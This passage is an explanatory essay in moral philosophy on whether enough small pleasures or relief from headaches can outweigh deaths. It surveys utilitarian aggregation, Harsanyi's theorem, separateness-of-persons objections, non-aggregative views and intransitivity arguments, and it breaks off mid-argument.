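# Can enough pleasure justify a number of deaths? The utilitarian case for adding up welfare, and its critics

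## What does it mean for pleasure to outweigh deaths?

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that people should always promote overall welfare, where welfare means how well a life goes for the person living it. Utilitarians calculate overall welfare by adding up everyone's gains and losses. Many small gains can add up to more than a large loss, so the theory seems to imply that enough small pleasures, or enough relief from small pains, can outweigh one death, or a hundred. Critics see this as a reason to reject utilitarianism. Some utilitarians accept the implication and argue that nearly everyone else is committed to it too.

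The philosopher Alastair Norcross posed the problem in *Comparing Harms* (1997) with a case that later writers have kept returning to. A vast number of people have fairly minor headaches that will last another hour unless someone kills an innocent person. Norcross uses the name "life for headaches" for the claim that some finite number of headaches would make the killing permissible. He acknowledges that many people think no number could be enough. He argues that anyone who judges acts purely by their results will find the claim very hard to avoid, because a series of intermediate injuries connects a death to a headache.

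### The rule of adding

*Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online introduction to the theory, divides utilitarianism into four parts. Consequentialism is the view that one ought always to promote overall value, so an act such as killing or lying is wrong only because of its consequences. Under welfarism, the value of an outcome depends entirely on the welfare of the individuals in it. Under impartiality, a given amount of welfare is equally valuable no matter who has it. Aggregation means adding up different people's benefits and harms and comparing the totals, so improving five lives by some amount is five times as good as improving one life by that amount.

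Classical utilitarians also accepted hedonism, the view that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experience. The claim that enough pleasure can outweigh a number of deaths does not depend on this view. A person might think that friendship and knowledge make a life go well whether or not anyone enjoys them. As long as a small pleasure still counts as some benefit, such benefits can be added up across enough people to outweigh the deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists eleven claims within classical utilitarianism and notes that most pairs of them are logically independent. So a reader who cannot accept trading a life for the relief of headaches may be able to reject adding up welfare and still keep much of classical utilitarianism.

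Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, is a clear source of the idea that welfare can be added up. His *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) describes a community as a fictitious body whose interest is the sum of its members' interests. To judge an act, Bentham starts with one person it will affect, values each pleasure and pain it will bring them by such things as its intensity, duration and certainty, and strikes a balance. He then does the same for everyone else affected and adds up the balances. His list of things to measure also includes "extent", the number of people affected, so a very mild pleasure can make up for its low intensity by reaching many people. He did not expect anyone to follow this whole procedure before every moral judgement, but he thought judgements became more exact as they came closer to it.

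A century later, Henry Sidgwick stated the theory more carefully in *Methods of Ethics*. He defined right conduct as whatever will produce the greatest amount of happiness on the whole, counting everyone whose happiness the conduct affects. He acknowledged that this assumes every pleasure and pain has a quantity on a single scale, and that a pain and an equal pleasure cancel out. Without such a scale, he wrote, trying to maximise the sum would be "a mathematical absurdity", and he accepted that any good objection to the scale is an objection to utilitarianism.

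### The claim, stated exactly

Let L be the welfare that a person loses by dying, and n the number of people who die. Let b be the small benefit that each of N other people receives. The claim is then:

Suppose each death reduces total welfare by L, and each person who benefits gains b, where b is greater than zero. Then for any finite number of deaths n, there is a finite number of people N such that N × b > n × L.

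The proof is to choose any whole number N larger than n × L ÷ b. Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but critics question whether deaths and small pleasures behave like the quantities in the formula. It requires that L and b be finite amounts on the same scale, that b stay above zero, and that each new beneficiary add a full b to the total.

If a death removed an infinite amount of welfare, no finite crowd could outweigh it. A life lasts a finite time, so its loss could be infinitely bad only if some part of the life had infinite value, or if death were bad in a way that can't be measured in lost hours. The size of the crowd, N, must also be finite. Someone could grant that an endless supply of headaches would be worse than a death and still deny that any finite number would be. Norcross's phrase "vast (but finite)" rules out that reply. The number of deaths, n, has no upper limit. A million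 deaths require a larger crowd than one death does, but some finite crowd is always large enough. N is chosen after the number of deaths and the size of the benefit are fixed, and no single crowd is large enough to justify every number of deaths.

The requirement that each person add a full b is easy to overlook. If each further headache counted half as much as the one before, the total would stay below twice the badness of the first, however many headaches there were, and a death could be worse than all of them combined. A utilitarian will reply that the two-millionth person's head hurts as much as the first person's, and that impartiality forbids discounting a pain because of the order in which it is counted.

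### A worked example

Suppose that a death deprives someone of 40 years of enjoyable life, with 16 waking hours a day, or about 234,000 good hours. Suppose also that a small pleasure, such as a good cup of coffee, is worth a tenth of a good hour. Then about 2.34 million such pleasures, one each for 2.34 million people, match one death, and any more outweigh it. Roughly eight billion people are alive, and one such pleasure for each of them would outweigh about 3,400 deaths. On these figures, the claim applies even to populations that could exist.

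All these numbers rest on assumptions, and the tenth of an hour is only an illustration. The sum treats every waking hour as equally good and sleep as worth nothing. It counts death as bad only for the hours it removes, and leaves out fear, grief and whatever the person had hoped to finish. If a death removes 60 years, it takes about 3.5 million pleasures to balance it. If instead each pleasure is worth only a thousandth of a good hour, it takes about 234 million people to balance a single death. Counting the loss to ten mourners, at a thousand good hours each, adds another 100,000 coffee drinkers to the total. Each of these changes puts a different finite number into the same formula, so enough pleasures would still outweigh a death. A critic who rejects that conclusion has to deny that the formula applies.

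Utilitarians do not always favor the majority, since an act can benefit most people and still lower total happiness if the few lose much more than the many gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls the theory's popular summary, "the greatest happiness for the greatest number", misleading. With the figures above, two million people who each want a small pleasure have 200,000 good hours at stake in total, and the one person who would die has 233,760, so a utilitarian would save that person.

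### Four distinctions

Life for headaches is a thesis about what someone may do, whereas the formula only ranks outcomes. Consequentialists judge what someone may do by which outcome is better, but others can treat these as separate questions. Dorsey (2009), in *Headaches, Lives and Value*, states a version that doesn't involve killing, in which relieving some number of headaches outweighs the good life of an innocent person. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, also compares only outcomes when he attacks the principle that one premature death is worse than any number of people having moderate headaches for a day. A deontologist, who holds that morality forbids some acts even when they would have the best results, can agree with Norcross about the outcomes and still forbid the killing. Kelleher (2014), in *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation*, takes this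 position for the sake of argument. He lets small benefits add up without limit in judging which outcome is better, but resists adding them up that way in judging what one ought to do.

A consequentialist could also, more oddly, permit the killing without thinking its outcome better. Suppose that a death and a vast number of headaches are incomparable, meaning that neither is worse and they are not roughly equal. Norcross considers two rules a consequentialist might apply. If an act is permissible whenever no alternative is better, the killing is permissible even though it doesn't make things better overall. If a permissible act must be at least as good as every alternative, both killing the person and letting the headaches continue are wrong, so there is no permissible option.

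Norcross's case involves killing, but much of the later literature is about choosing whom to help. Kelleher asks whether one may relieve some finite number of headaches instead of saving an innocent person's life. T. M. Scanlon's case of a man receiving electric shocks in a television transmitter room, while millions watch a match, also concerns whether to help. For a utilitarian, the difference between killing and failing to save matters only through its effects, such as the fear that spreads when people learn that others may kill them for the general good. Others think the difference itself matters a great deal. They can allow a health service to pay for painkillers with money that would have bought one patient a few more years, but forbid it to kill a patient for the same amount of relief. Examples from public policy, such as speed limits that save time but lead to some deaths, therefore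 bear more directly on the cases about whom to help than on Norcross's.

Relieving a pain counts the same as providing an equal pleasure on Sidgwick's scale. Some people reject this scale because they think suffering has a moral urgency that enjoyment lacks. They could agree that enough headaches outweigh a death but deny that any number of cups of coffee do. Awkwardly for this position, if enjoyment counts for little, fewer headaches are needed to outweigh a painless death, because much of what makes death bad in the calculation above is the enjoyment it prevents. If only suffering counted, a painless death that nobody mourned would not be bad at all, and one headache would outweigh it.

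The last distinction is whether the people who benefit already exist, as the people with headaches do in Norcross's case. Classical utilitarians accept the total view, on which one population is better than another if and only if it contains more total welfare. One can raise the total by making existing people better off or by creating new people whose lives are good. Sidgwick concluded that a population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness reaches its maximum. So the N people in the formula might be people who will exist only if someone creates them. One can accept the claim for existing people and reject it for these, because a person with a headache loses something if nobody helps, while a person who is never created isn't there to lose anything. Someone who holds the total view will answer that the happiness would be just as real once it existed.

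These distinctions don't change a classical utilitarian's answer, but for everyone else they make some versions of the claim much easier to believe than others. On the mildest version, it would only be a better outcome if millions of existing people were free of pain and one person whom nobody could reach in time had died. On the most demanding version, one may kill a person to create many new people who will each enjoy themselves a little.

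### Three positions

*Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots* (Liao and Lim 2024) uses two cases to sort the main views. In one, a rescuer can either save Ann's life or spare some number of other people from having liver spots for life. In the other, the rescuer can either save Bob's life or save some number of people from losing both legs. Full aggregation holds that enough benefits, however small, can outweigh any harm to one person, so with large enough numbers the rescuer lets both Ann and Bob die. Anti-aggregation holds that the person with the most at stake should get the help however many people are on the other side, so the rescuer saves both. Limited aggregation, which Zhang (2024) calls partial in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, lets lesser harms add up against a greater one only if they are close enough to it in seriousness. Its defenders would save Ann rather than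 prevent any number of cases of liver spots, but would let Bob die if enough people would otherwise lose their legs. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart 2024) draws the line in a similar place, so that cases of paraplegia can together outweigh a death but lost fingers cannot. Liao and Lim offer their view as an account of what one ought to do and stay neutral on whether Ann's survival is the better outcome.

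Economists sometimes use the word "aggregation" for a much weaker principle. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto 2025) defines it as the principle that one person's tiny loss should not take priority over great gains for everyone else. Hardly anyone would object to that, but it doesn't support trading one life for the relief of many headaches, because there one person's loss is great and everyone else's gains are tiny.

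Full aggregation is less unusual than the headache case makes it seem. According to *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens*, common principles for setting health priorities already work this way, so enough cases of toenail fungus can outweigh one early death. Anti-aggregation avoids that result, but it requires saving Bob even if a million people lose their legs. Most people find both verdicts hard to accept, which is the main attraction of the limited view. Its defenders then have to explain why enough lost legs can outweigh a life when no number of liver spots can.

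## Why add up the welfare of different people?

Utilitarians argue that one person's pain is bad, and that a second person's equal pain is just as bad even if someone else is in pain too. They conclude that it is worse for two people to be in pain than for one, and that whoever relieves more people does more good. The British philosopher Derek Parfit defended this reasoning in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), writing, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He was replying to John Taurek, who had argued that someone with enough of a drug to save either one man, David, or five strangers has no duty to save the five.

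Taurek denied that the sufferings of different people add up. C. S. Lewis had similarly written, before him, that if two people in a room each have a toothache, nobody in the room suffers twice one toothache. Parfit answered that suffering can add up without any one person feeling the total. A person can judge that fifty minor headaches would be worse for him than one migraine, even though he would never feel all fifty at once. If fifty people each have one such headache, and each hurts as much, the total suffering is the same as if one person had all fifty. Someone who counts only what one person can feel could, by the same reasoning, count only what one person can feel at one moment, and then an hour of agony would be no worse than a second of it.

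Parfit's argument needs more than the premise that people are equals. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, points out that Taurek also claimed to treat people as equals, and compares Parfit's and Taurek's views to voting rules. Parfit's is like majority rule, in which the larger side wins. Taurek's is like a unanimity rule, in which every voter has a veto, because he lets no group outweigh a single person with as much at stake. Both rules are anonymous, meaning that the result stays the same if two voters swap preferences. Only majority rule is also responsive, meaning that one more vote breaks a tie. Muñoz concludes that Parfit needs responsiveness as an extra premise, and that Taurek can reject it.

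Most people will readily accept responsiveness, since without it saving a million lives would be no better than saving one. But it only covers cases where everyone has the same amount at stake. It supports saving five lives rather than one, but doesn't settle whether curing headaches could outweigh saving a life. Parfit himself did not think that one must cure two headaches rather than save a life. To weigh small gains against a large loss, a utilitarian needs a reason to add amounts of welfare as well as to count people.

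### Harsanyi's theorem

The classical utilitarians gave little argument for adding up different people's welfare. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham told his readers to sum people's gains and losses but never defended doing so. The economist John Harsanyi supplied a defence, which first appeared in full in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

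His proof concerns prospects, which are gambles that give each possible outcome a probability, and a fixed group of people. For each person there is a ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person. There is also an overall ranking, by how good they are all things considered. Harsanyi assumed that all these rankings satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. There are four:

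- Completeness: any two prospects can be ranked, if only as equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others does not change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when the chance of A is high enough, and worse than B when it is low enough.

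If a ranking satisfies these axioms, one can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the better of two prospects is always the one with the higher expected utility. A prospect's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

Harsanyi's remaining assumption, the Pareto principle, connects the people to the whole. If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. A stronger version adds that a prospect is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. From these assumptions it follows that overall value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. In the notation of Mongin (1994), where u is overall utility and u₁ to uₙ are the utilities of n people:

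u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

The a's are weights, and b is a constant that doesn't affect comparisons. Under the stronger Pareto principle, every weight is positive. If it also doesn't matter who has which level of welfare, we can put everyone's utility on one scale with equal weights.

None of the assumptions is about adding up different people's welfare, so it may be unclear where the sum comes from. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains it with an example. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. Suppose an apple is exactly as good for Ann as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. Her utility for an apple is then 0.6. Suppose Bob's utility for a strawberry, found in the same way, is 0.8. How good is it overall if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets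 a strawberry?

Consider two lotteries, each settled by tossing a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Lottery 2 | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

In both lotteries Ann has an even chance of an apple and otherwise gets a coconut, so they are equally good for her. They are equally good for Bob too, because he has an even chance of a strawberry in each. By the Pareto principle they are equally good overall. Write V for overall value, with Ann's fruit first, and let V(coconut, coconut) be 0. Then:

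½ × V(apple, strawberry) + ½ × 0 = ½ × V(apple, coconut) + ½ × V(coconut, strawberry)

Doubling both sides shows that the value of both people getting their fruit equals the value of Ann alone getting hers plus the value of Bob alone getting his. When only Ann's fruit varies, the overall ranking must match hers, so giving her an apple is worth 0.6 times as much as giving her a banana. Likewise, giving Bob a strawberry is worth 0.8 times as much as giving him a banana. If a banana counts equally whoever gets it, giving Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry is worth 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 bananas.

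The fruit example's reasoning also applies to a death and a headache. Let A be a normal life, B the same life with one extra headache, and C an early death. By continuity, a small enough chance of death is worth taking to avoid the headache. Suppose the break-even chance is one in ten million. Then a death reduces utility ten million times as much as a headache does, and if everyone's utility has equal weight, ten million and one headaches outweigh a death.

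So continuity already excludes lexical priority, on which any gain in one kind of value outweighs any amount of another. Someone who gives life this priority over relief from headaches will reject Harsanyi's premise, and the theorem gives them no independent reason to accept it. But the theorem does show that if they keep the other assumptions and treat people impartially, they must also think that nobody should take even the smallest risk of death to avoid a headache.

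The Pareto principle and independence have critics too. In the first lottery, the two people do well or badly together, while in the second, one is certain to end up with a coconut and the other with something better. An egalitarian may therefore prefer the first, which conflicts with the Pareto principle because the two lotteries are equally good for each person. Independence is doubtful if fairness matters in itself. Suppose there is one banana, and it would be equally good to give it to Ann or to Bob. Many people think it would be better still to toss a coin for it, but independence implies that the toss is exactly as good as giving the banana to either of them. These are serious objections to the theorem as a proof of utilitarianism. They give less support to someone who objects to trading a life for headaches, because a person can care about equality and fair chances and still think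 that enough headaches are worse than a death.

The best-known objection to Harsanyi's argument comes from the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark. They accept the proof but point out that its utilities represent how people rank gambles and need not measure welfare. Suppose that utility is the square root of welfare. If two people have five units of welfare each, their total utility is about 4.5. If one has ten units and the other has none, it is about 3.2. Total welfare is the same in both cases, but Harsanyi's formula favors the equal one. To reach utilitarianism, he also needs the premise that a prospect is better for someone exactly when it gives them more expected welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this Bernoulli's hypothesis. It implies that an even chance of doubling or losing all one's welfare is just as good as keeping what one has, which is hard to believe.

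Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "welfare" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory gave it one. Saying that one box is twice the size of another could mean twice the height or twice the volume, and there may be no fact about which. Similarly, she argues, there was no precise older quantity for Harsanyi to have confused with his utilities. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend him differently. They start with the utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes, assume that it extends to lotteries in a way that meets the theorem's conditions, and use the theorem to derive a ranking of outcomes by a weighted version of the utilitarian sum.

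This dispute matters less than one might expect to whether small pleasures can outweigh deaths. If Sen and Weymark are right, the theorem may support a view that gives extra weight to people who are badly off, but that view also adds up welfare across people once the weights are applied.

### Extra weight for the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it. In the headache case, it gives extra weight to saving the person who would die, because that person would end up much worse off than anyone else. This raises the number of headaches that would have to be relieved to justify the death, but a large enough number would still justify it.

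If value is again the square root of welfare, one person's fall from 100 units to 0 is a loss in value of 10. Each person who rises from 100 to 101 adds √101 − 10, or about 0.0499, so it takes 201 such people to outweigh the loss, whereas under plain addition 101 are enough. If the beneficiaries start at 10,000 units, it takes 2,001. If they start at 1 and rise to 2, it takes only 25, far fewer than plain addition requires. A prioritarian can therefore be more willing than a utilitarian to sacrifice one well-off person for small benefits to the poor.

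A steeper curve doesn't help much. A logarithm falls without limit as welfare approaches zero, so it would make a fall to exactly 0 infinitely bad. But 926 people rising from 100 to 101 would still outweigh one person's fall from 100 to 0.01. Few deaths are a fall to zero anyway if one counts the whole life, since someone who dies at forty has already had forty years.

Priority for the worse off may still explain why people resist the trade. Parfit tests this with a case in which the one person would not end up worse off than the others. We can save either one person with arthritis from going blind or any number of blind people from getting arthritis. Blindness is assumed to be the greater harm, so someone who refuses to add up small harms should save the one person, however many others there are. Anyone who hesitates to do so was probably resisting the original trade out of concern for whoever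 would be worst off. That concern doesn't favor the one person here, because anyone left without help would be both blind and arthritic. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* (Chappell and Meissner 2023) supports Parfit's argument with a choice between giving five more years of life to each of a million children with cancer and giving fifty more years to one adult. The adult would gain more than any one child, but it is hard to believe that he should be the one helped.

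These cases count against the idea that the largest individual stake should always take precedence, but they don't show that priority fully explains the original reaction. Chappell and Meissner concede that with any finite weighting, enough small pleasures will outweigh one person's agony. Those who think that no number could do so need a different kind of objection.

### The separateness of persons

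It makes sense to accept an hour of discomfort at the dentist to prevent more pain later. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this way of choosing from one person to a whole society, as if all its members were one person. His conclusion, "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons," became the slogan of the objection. Thomas Nagel had written a year earlier, in *The Possibility of Altruism*, that the theory treats different people's desires as the desires of a "mass person". Robert Nozick added in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that when one person gives something up for the sake of others, there is no social entity that gains from the sacrifice, only other individual people.

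This is often an unfair account of how utilitarians reason. It fits those who imagine living everyone's life in turn and ask what they would prefer, but Harsanyi's theorem involves no such exercise, and each person in it keeps a separate ranking throughout. Utilitarians know that people are distinct, so the objection has to be that this fact matters morally in some way they leave out. Critics have meant at least three things by this.

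One objection to adding up different people's welfare concerns compensation. A dental patient benefits from the discomfort she endures, but a man whose death cures other people's headaches gets nothing in return. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) accepts that benefits to strangers cannot compensate the man, but denies that they therefore cannot outweigh his loss. A benefit must go to him to compensate him, but it may outweigh his loss simply by being greater. Parfit argues that Rawls and others move from the undeniable claim about compensation to a claim about weighing that a utilitarian can reject. For example, many people think it is justified to tax some people to pay for benefits to others, even without compensating those who are taxed.

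The compensation argument has another weakness when the choice is about whom to help. If the rescuer saves the one person, the people with headaches stay in pain, and nobody compensates them either. Someone bears an uncompensated loss whatever the rescuer does, so the lack of compensation is no reason to prevent one loss rather than the other. The rescuer has to compare the losses, which again raises the question of whether to add them up across people.

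Parfit also tried to weaken the objection by defending what he called the Reductionist View. On this view, a person's existence involves nothing more than a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events, much as a nation's existence involves nothing more than its citizens living together on its territory. If this view is true, the boundaries between lives are less deep than most people suppose, and it is more plausible to care more about how much suffering there is and less about whose it is. Utilitarians would then be adding up welfare across lives because they think even a single life is less unified than it seems, not because they treat everyone as one giant person.

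Parfit saw that this argument can also work against utilitarianism. Suppose we could impose a hardship on a child either for his own greater benefit as an adult or for a similar benefit to his younger brother. Most people think only the second would be unfair. A Reductionist may start to see the child and the adult he becomes as rather like two people, and conclude that imposing the hardship is unfair in both cases. Parfit claimed only that his view of persons makes utilitarianism more plausible, and left open by how much. Nagel replied that the concern for fair distribution requires only that people are distinct from one another at one time, whatever makes someone the same person over the years. His reply fits the headache case well, since the person who would die and the people in pain are all alive at once.

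Nozick gave a second version of the objection. He wrote that using a person for someone else's benefit fails to respect him as a separate individual with one life to lead, who gets no "overbalancing good" in return. This idea helped motivate his side constraints, which are limits on what one may do to a person even for the sake of a better outcome. Chappell and Meissner answer that the people who need help are also individuals with only one life each. For a utilitarian, someone who would be made worse off in order to help them is not entitled to veto this just because he is a separate person.

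A ban on using people is compatible with adding up welfare. It forbids killing one person to save five lives as firmly as it forbids killing him to cure headaches, so it does not depend on headaches being minor. It also does not apply when nobody is used, as when a rescuer has time to go to only one of two places. Someone who accepts Nozick's constraints could add up everyone's gains and losses in that case exactly as a utilitarian does.

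In *Two Dogmas of Deontology*, Norcross (2008) makes a related distinction between two forms of the separateness objection. One is a refusal to add up welfare when judging which outcome is better, and the other is a refusal to add it up when judging what one may do. He considers the first untenable. He argues that the second relies on distinctions whose moral importance almost all consequentialists deny, so separateness poses no special threat to them. This is a fair account of where the disagreement lies, but it will not persuade someone who finds those distinctions compelling, since the fact that consequentialists deny their importance is no evidence that they are unimportant.

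### Does what happens to different people have a sum?

The third version of the objection holds that what happens to each person matters, but that there is no total of how much it matters. Chappell (2025), in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, replies that people who refuse to add are the ones who fail to value people separately. He argues that valuing people separately means having a separate desire for each person's welfare. Someone who would be content with either fudge or chocolate doesn't have two separate desires, whereas someone who does will want both satisfied and be more disappointed if neither is. So a person who cares about each of five strangers separately will care more about saving five than about saving one.

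Chappell contrasts two characters, Aggregating Amy and Generic Jim. Amy wants each person to flourish, and is more troubled the more people suffer. Jim wants only that the worst-off position be as good as possible, so he stops caring about someone's pain once he finds a person who is worse off. Chappell thinks Amy is obviously the better person, and the one who respects separate individuals. Her concern also answers the complaint that utilitarians treat people like banknotes, replaceable without regret. If Amy can save only one of two people, she is torn and grieves for the one she loses, whereas someone choosing between a $20 bill and two tens would feel neither conflict nor loss.

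The argument is strong against Jim and anyone who thinks a second victim makes no difference. It is weaker as a defence of trading a life for the relief of headaches. Amy could have a separate desire for each person's welfare and still want one stranger to live more than she wants any number of others to be free of headaches. To rule that out, Chappell needs each desire to have a finite strength that adds to the strength of the others. This does not follow from the desires being separate. Harsanyi secured something similar by assuming continuity.

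Patrick Wu defends the opposite thesis in *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, a recent paper whose central example is a stagehand who collapses just before an opera begins. Helping him would briefly delay the show for an audience of a googol people (1 followed by a hundred zeros). Wu first asks how much the delay would matter on its own, if a stage manager had caused it by chatting. If it would matter enormously, people's intuitions about huge crowds are badly wrong, and there is little reason to trust the intuition that one should help the stagehand. If it would matter little, as it seems to Wu, then small harms to separate people don't add up even when nothing more serious competes with them. He thinks this challenges every compromise view on which harms add up in some choices but not in others. He admits that some intuitions support adding up harms, since a thousand deaths can seem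 a disaster when one death does not.

Wu uses comparisons with other properties to explain how something could matter in each person's case and have no total. Two people's weights can be added together, but their sprinting abilities can't. If one person runs the hundred meters in twenty seconds and another in nineteen, it makes no sense to ask whether together they are better than Usain Bolt. Curiosity doesn't add up either. One person can be much more curious than another, but no number of mildly curious people adds up to one very curious child. Wu thinks the importance of what happens to someone is more like curiosity than weight, because it too depends on complex features of that person's point of view.

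The comparison shows that a property can come in degrees without having a sum, but it is less clear that welfare is such a property. Nobody adds Monday's curiosity to Tuesday's, but people do add pains within their own lives, as when they judge that fifty headaches would be worse than a migraine. Wu has to explain why amounts can be combined across days but not across people. The natural answer is that the days belong to one person, and the two sides disagree about whether that matters so much.

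Wu's own theory avoids Taurek's result that one may save one person and let two die. Under this theory, one tries to justify an act to each person it affects by pointing to what someone else has at stake, but each person's stake can be used to justify the act to only one other person. If a rescuer saves one person and lets two die, the survivor's stake can justify this to one of the two, but the other still has a complaint. If the rescuer saves the two, the stake of either one can justify this to the person who dies. When every option leaves someone with a complaint, one should choose the option whose strongest complaint is weakest. So one should help the stagehand however large the audience, and should also give two people $900 each rather than give another person $1,000. Giving the two people $900 leaves the third with a complaint worth only about $100, while giving her the $1,000 would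 leave one of them with a complaint worth $900.

The theory gives stranger results with other amounts. Wu leaves the strength of a partly answered complaint to intuition, but the money example suggests that it is the difference between the two stakes. If so, suppose one person could gain $1,000 and a thousand others could gain $499 each. Helping the thousand leaves a complaint of $501, and helping the one leaves no complaint above $499, so the one person gets the money. But if the smaller sum is $501, even two people would get the money instead of her. By the same reasoning, if losing both legs is slightly less than half as bad as dying, a rescuer must save one life and let a million people lose their legs. If it is slightly more than half as bad, the rescuer must let the one person die to save the legs of two.

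## Do small steps lead from one death to many headaches?

Harsanyi and Wu disagree about whether the welfare of different people has a total. Norcross's argument that preventing enough headaches can justify a death does not require such a total. It relies on comparing harms of similar seriousness, which people can do without adding anything up. Most would agree, for instance, that a broken ankle is worse than a mild sprain, but that it is worse for a great many people to have mild sprains than for one person to have a broken ankle.

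The argument concerns which outcome is better, where "better" just means "less bad":

1. One death is better than some number of severe mutilations, each to a different person.
2. That many mutilations are better than some larger number of lesser injuries.
3. Further steps of the same kind lead down to broken ankles, then to a larger number of mild sprains, and then to a still larger number of mild headaches.
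4. "Better than" is transitive, so comparisons like these carry over from one end of a series to the other.
5. So one death is better than some finite number of mild headaches.

Norcross uses this argument against a principle he calls Less, on which any number of mild headaches is less bad than one premature death. He contrasts it with a much stronger principle, Less′, on which any misfortune worse than a mild headache is worse than any number of mild headaches. Less′ implies that one person's mildly sprained ankle is worse than billions of people having mild headaches, which hardly anyone believes. Anyone who rejects Less′ accepts that enough mild headaches can outweigh some worse harms. To keep Less, they have to explain why this stops being true somewhere between a sprained ankle and a death.

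A shorter version of the argument has only two comparisons. One death is better than a million broken legs, and a million broken legs are better than ten billion mild headaches. The second comparison implies that ten thousand headaches are worse than one broken leg. Someone who doubts that can raise the number of headaches or add other injuries in between. The longer version uses small steps because they are harder to reject than large ones.

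People are most likely to resist the step from death to mutilation, since many think death is unlike any other harm. Norcross asks whether anyone could seriously believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. He doesn't try to refute a person who says yes, and there are theories of why no amount of lesser goods might outweigh a life. But people who say no can still try to resist his conclusion, most radically by denying premise 4.

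### Denying transitivity

If transitivity fails, one can accept every step from death to headaches and still hold that a death is worse than any number of headaches. Norcross shows what this would mean for someone who has to act. A runaway trolley with three cars is heading for a three-way fork, and if the driver does nothing, one car will go down each track. He can instead press a button to send all three cars down the same track. On the left track they will kill one person, on the middle track they will break a million people's legs, and on the right track they will give ten billion people mild headaches.

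Doing nothing causes all three harms, so pressing any button is better. But pressing the left button is better than pressing the middle one, the middle is better than the right, and the right is better than the left. Whichever button the driver presses, another would have been better, so a consequentialist must conclude that the driver has no permissible option. As Norcross notes, this conclusion might suit someone who already believes in moral dilemmas, but most consequentialists don't believe in them.

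Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin think that transitivity fails even within one person's life, where nobody has to add up the welfare of different people. In Temkin's version, life A contains two years of excruciating torture, and life B contains four years of slightly less intense torture. In each later life, the pain is a little milder than in the one before but lasts twice as long. The lives are otherwise alike and equally long. By life Y, after 24 doublings, the pain is that of a mild hangnail and lasts more than 33 million years. A seems better than B, B better than C, and so on down to Y. Yet Temkin judges that Y is better than A, because mild discomfort throughout a life, however long, would be preferable to two years of torture.

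Norcross accepts the individual steps and rejects the comparison between Y and A. He argues that nobody can imagine 33 million years of anything, so people picture two years of torture as a large part of a normal life. In proportion, it is more like two and a half minutes of torture in a life of eighty years. Temkin replied that the sequence might need far fewer steps, since a person can get from red to violet in about twelve small changes of color. Doubling two years twelve times would give a hangnail lasting 8,192 years. But the color comparison doesn't establish that a twelfth of the way from torture to a hangnail is a small enough step for doubling the length of the pain to make up for the drop in its intensity.

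Temkin explains his judgement by saying that torture has lexical priority over hangnails. On a ten-point scale of badness, two years of torture might score 7, while a hangnail could approach 1 as it lasts longer but never pass it. Norcross points out that this conflicts with the rest of the sequence. Each life is worse than the one before, so if the first scores 7, every later life, including the one with the hangnail, must score more than 7.

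Norcross also argues directly that a hangnail can be as bad as torture if it lasts long enough. Suppose that 998 blissful years make a life worth living even if it also contains two years of torture. A life that lasted only an hour, with a hangnail throughout, would surely not be better than that. So there should be some length of life with a hangnail, perhaps 100 years, that is as good as the life with torture. Now add 10,000 blissful years to the life with torture and 10,900 years with a hangnail to the other, and suppose that the extra 900 years make up for the discomfort. Both lives now last 11,000 years, one with a hangnail throughout and the other blissful except for two years of torture. Norcross concludes that they are equally good, whereas Temkin's judgement implies that the life with the hangnail is better.

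This argument assumes that equally good parts make equally good wholes, which Temkin need not grant. He thinks that how good an outcome is can depend on what it is compared with, so lives may not have fixed scores that carry over from one comparison to the next. Handfield replies in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that this view of value gives transitivity's critics little help because, on its most plausible interpretations, the view must be true for transitivity to fail, but its truth isn't enough to make transitivity fail.

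In *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, Nebel (2018) gives an objection that needs neither scores nor transitivity. He adds three years of ecstasy to every life in a similar sequence. The first life also has one year of agony, and Nebel assumes that the ecstasy exactly makes up for it, so this life is neither good nor bad overall. (Readers who think it would take more ecstasy can add more.) The second life has two years of slightly milder pain, the third has four, and each life is worse than the one before. The fourth life, with eight years of severe pain, is surely bad.

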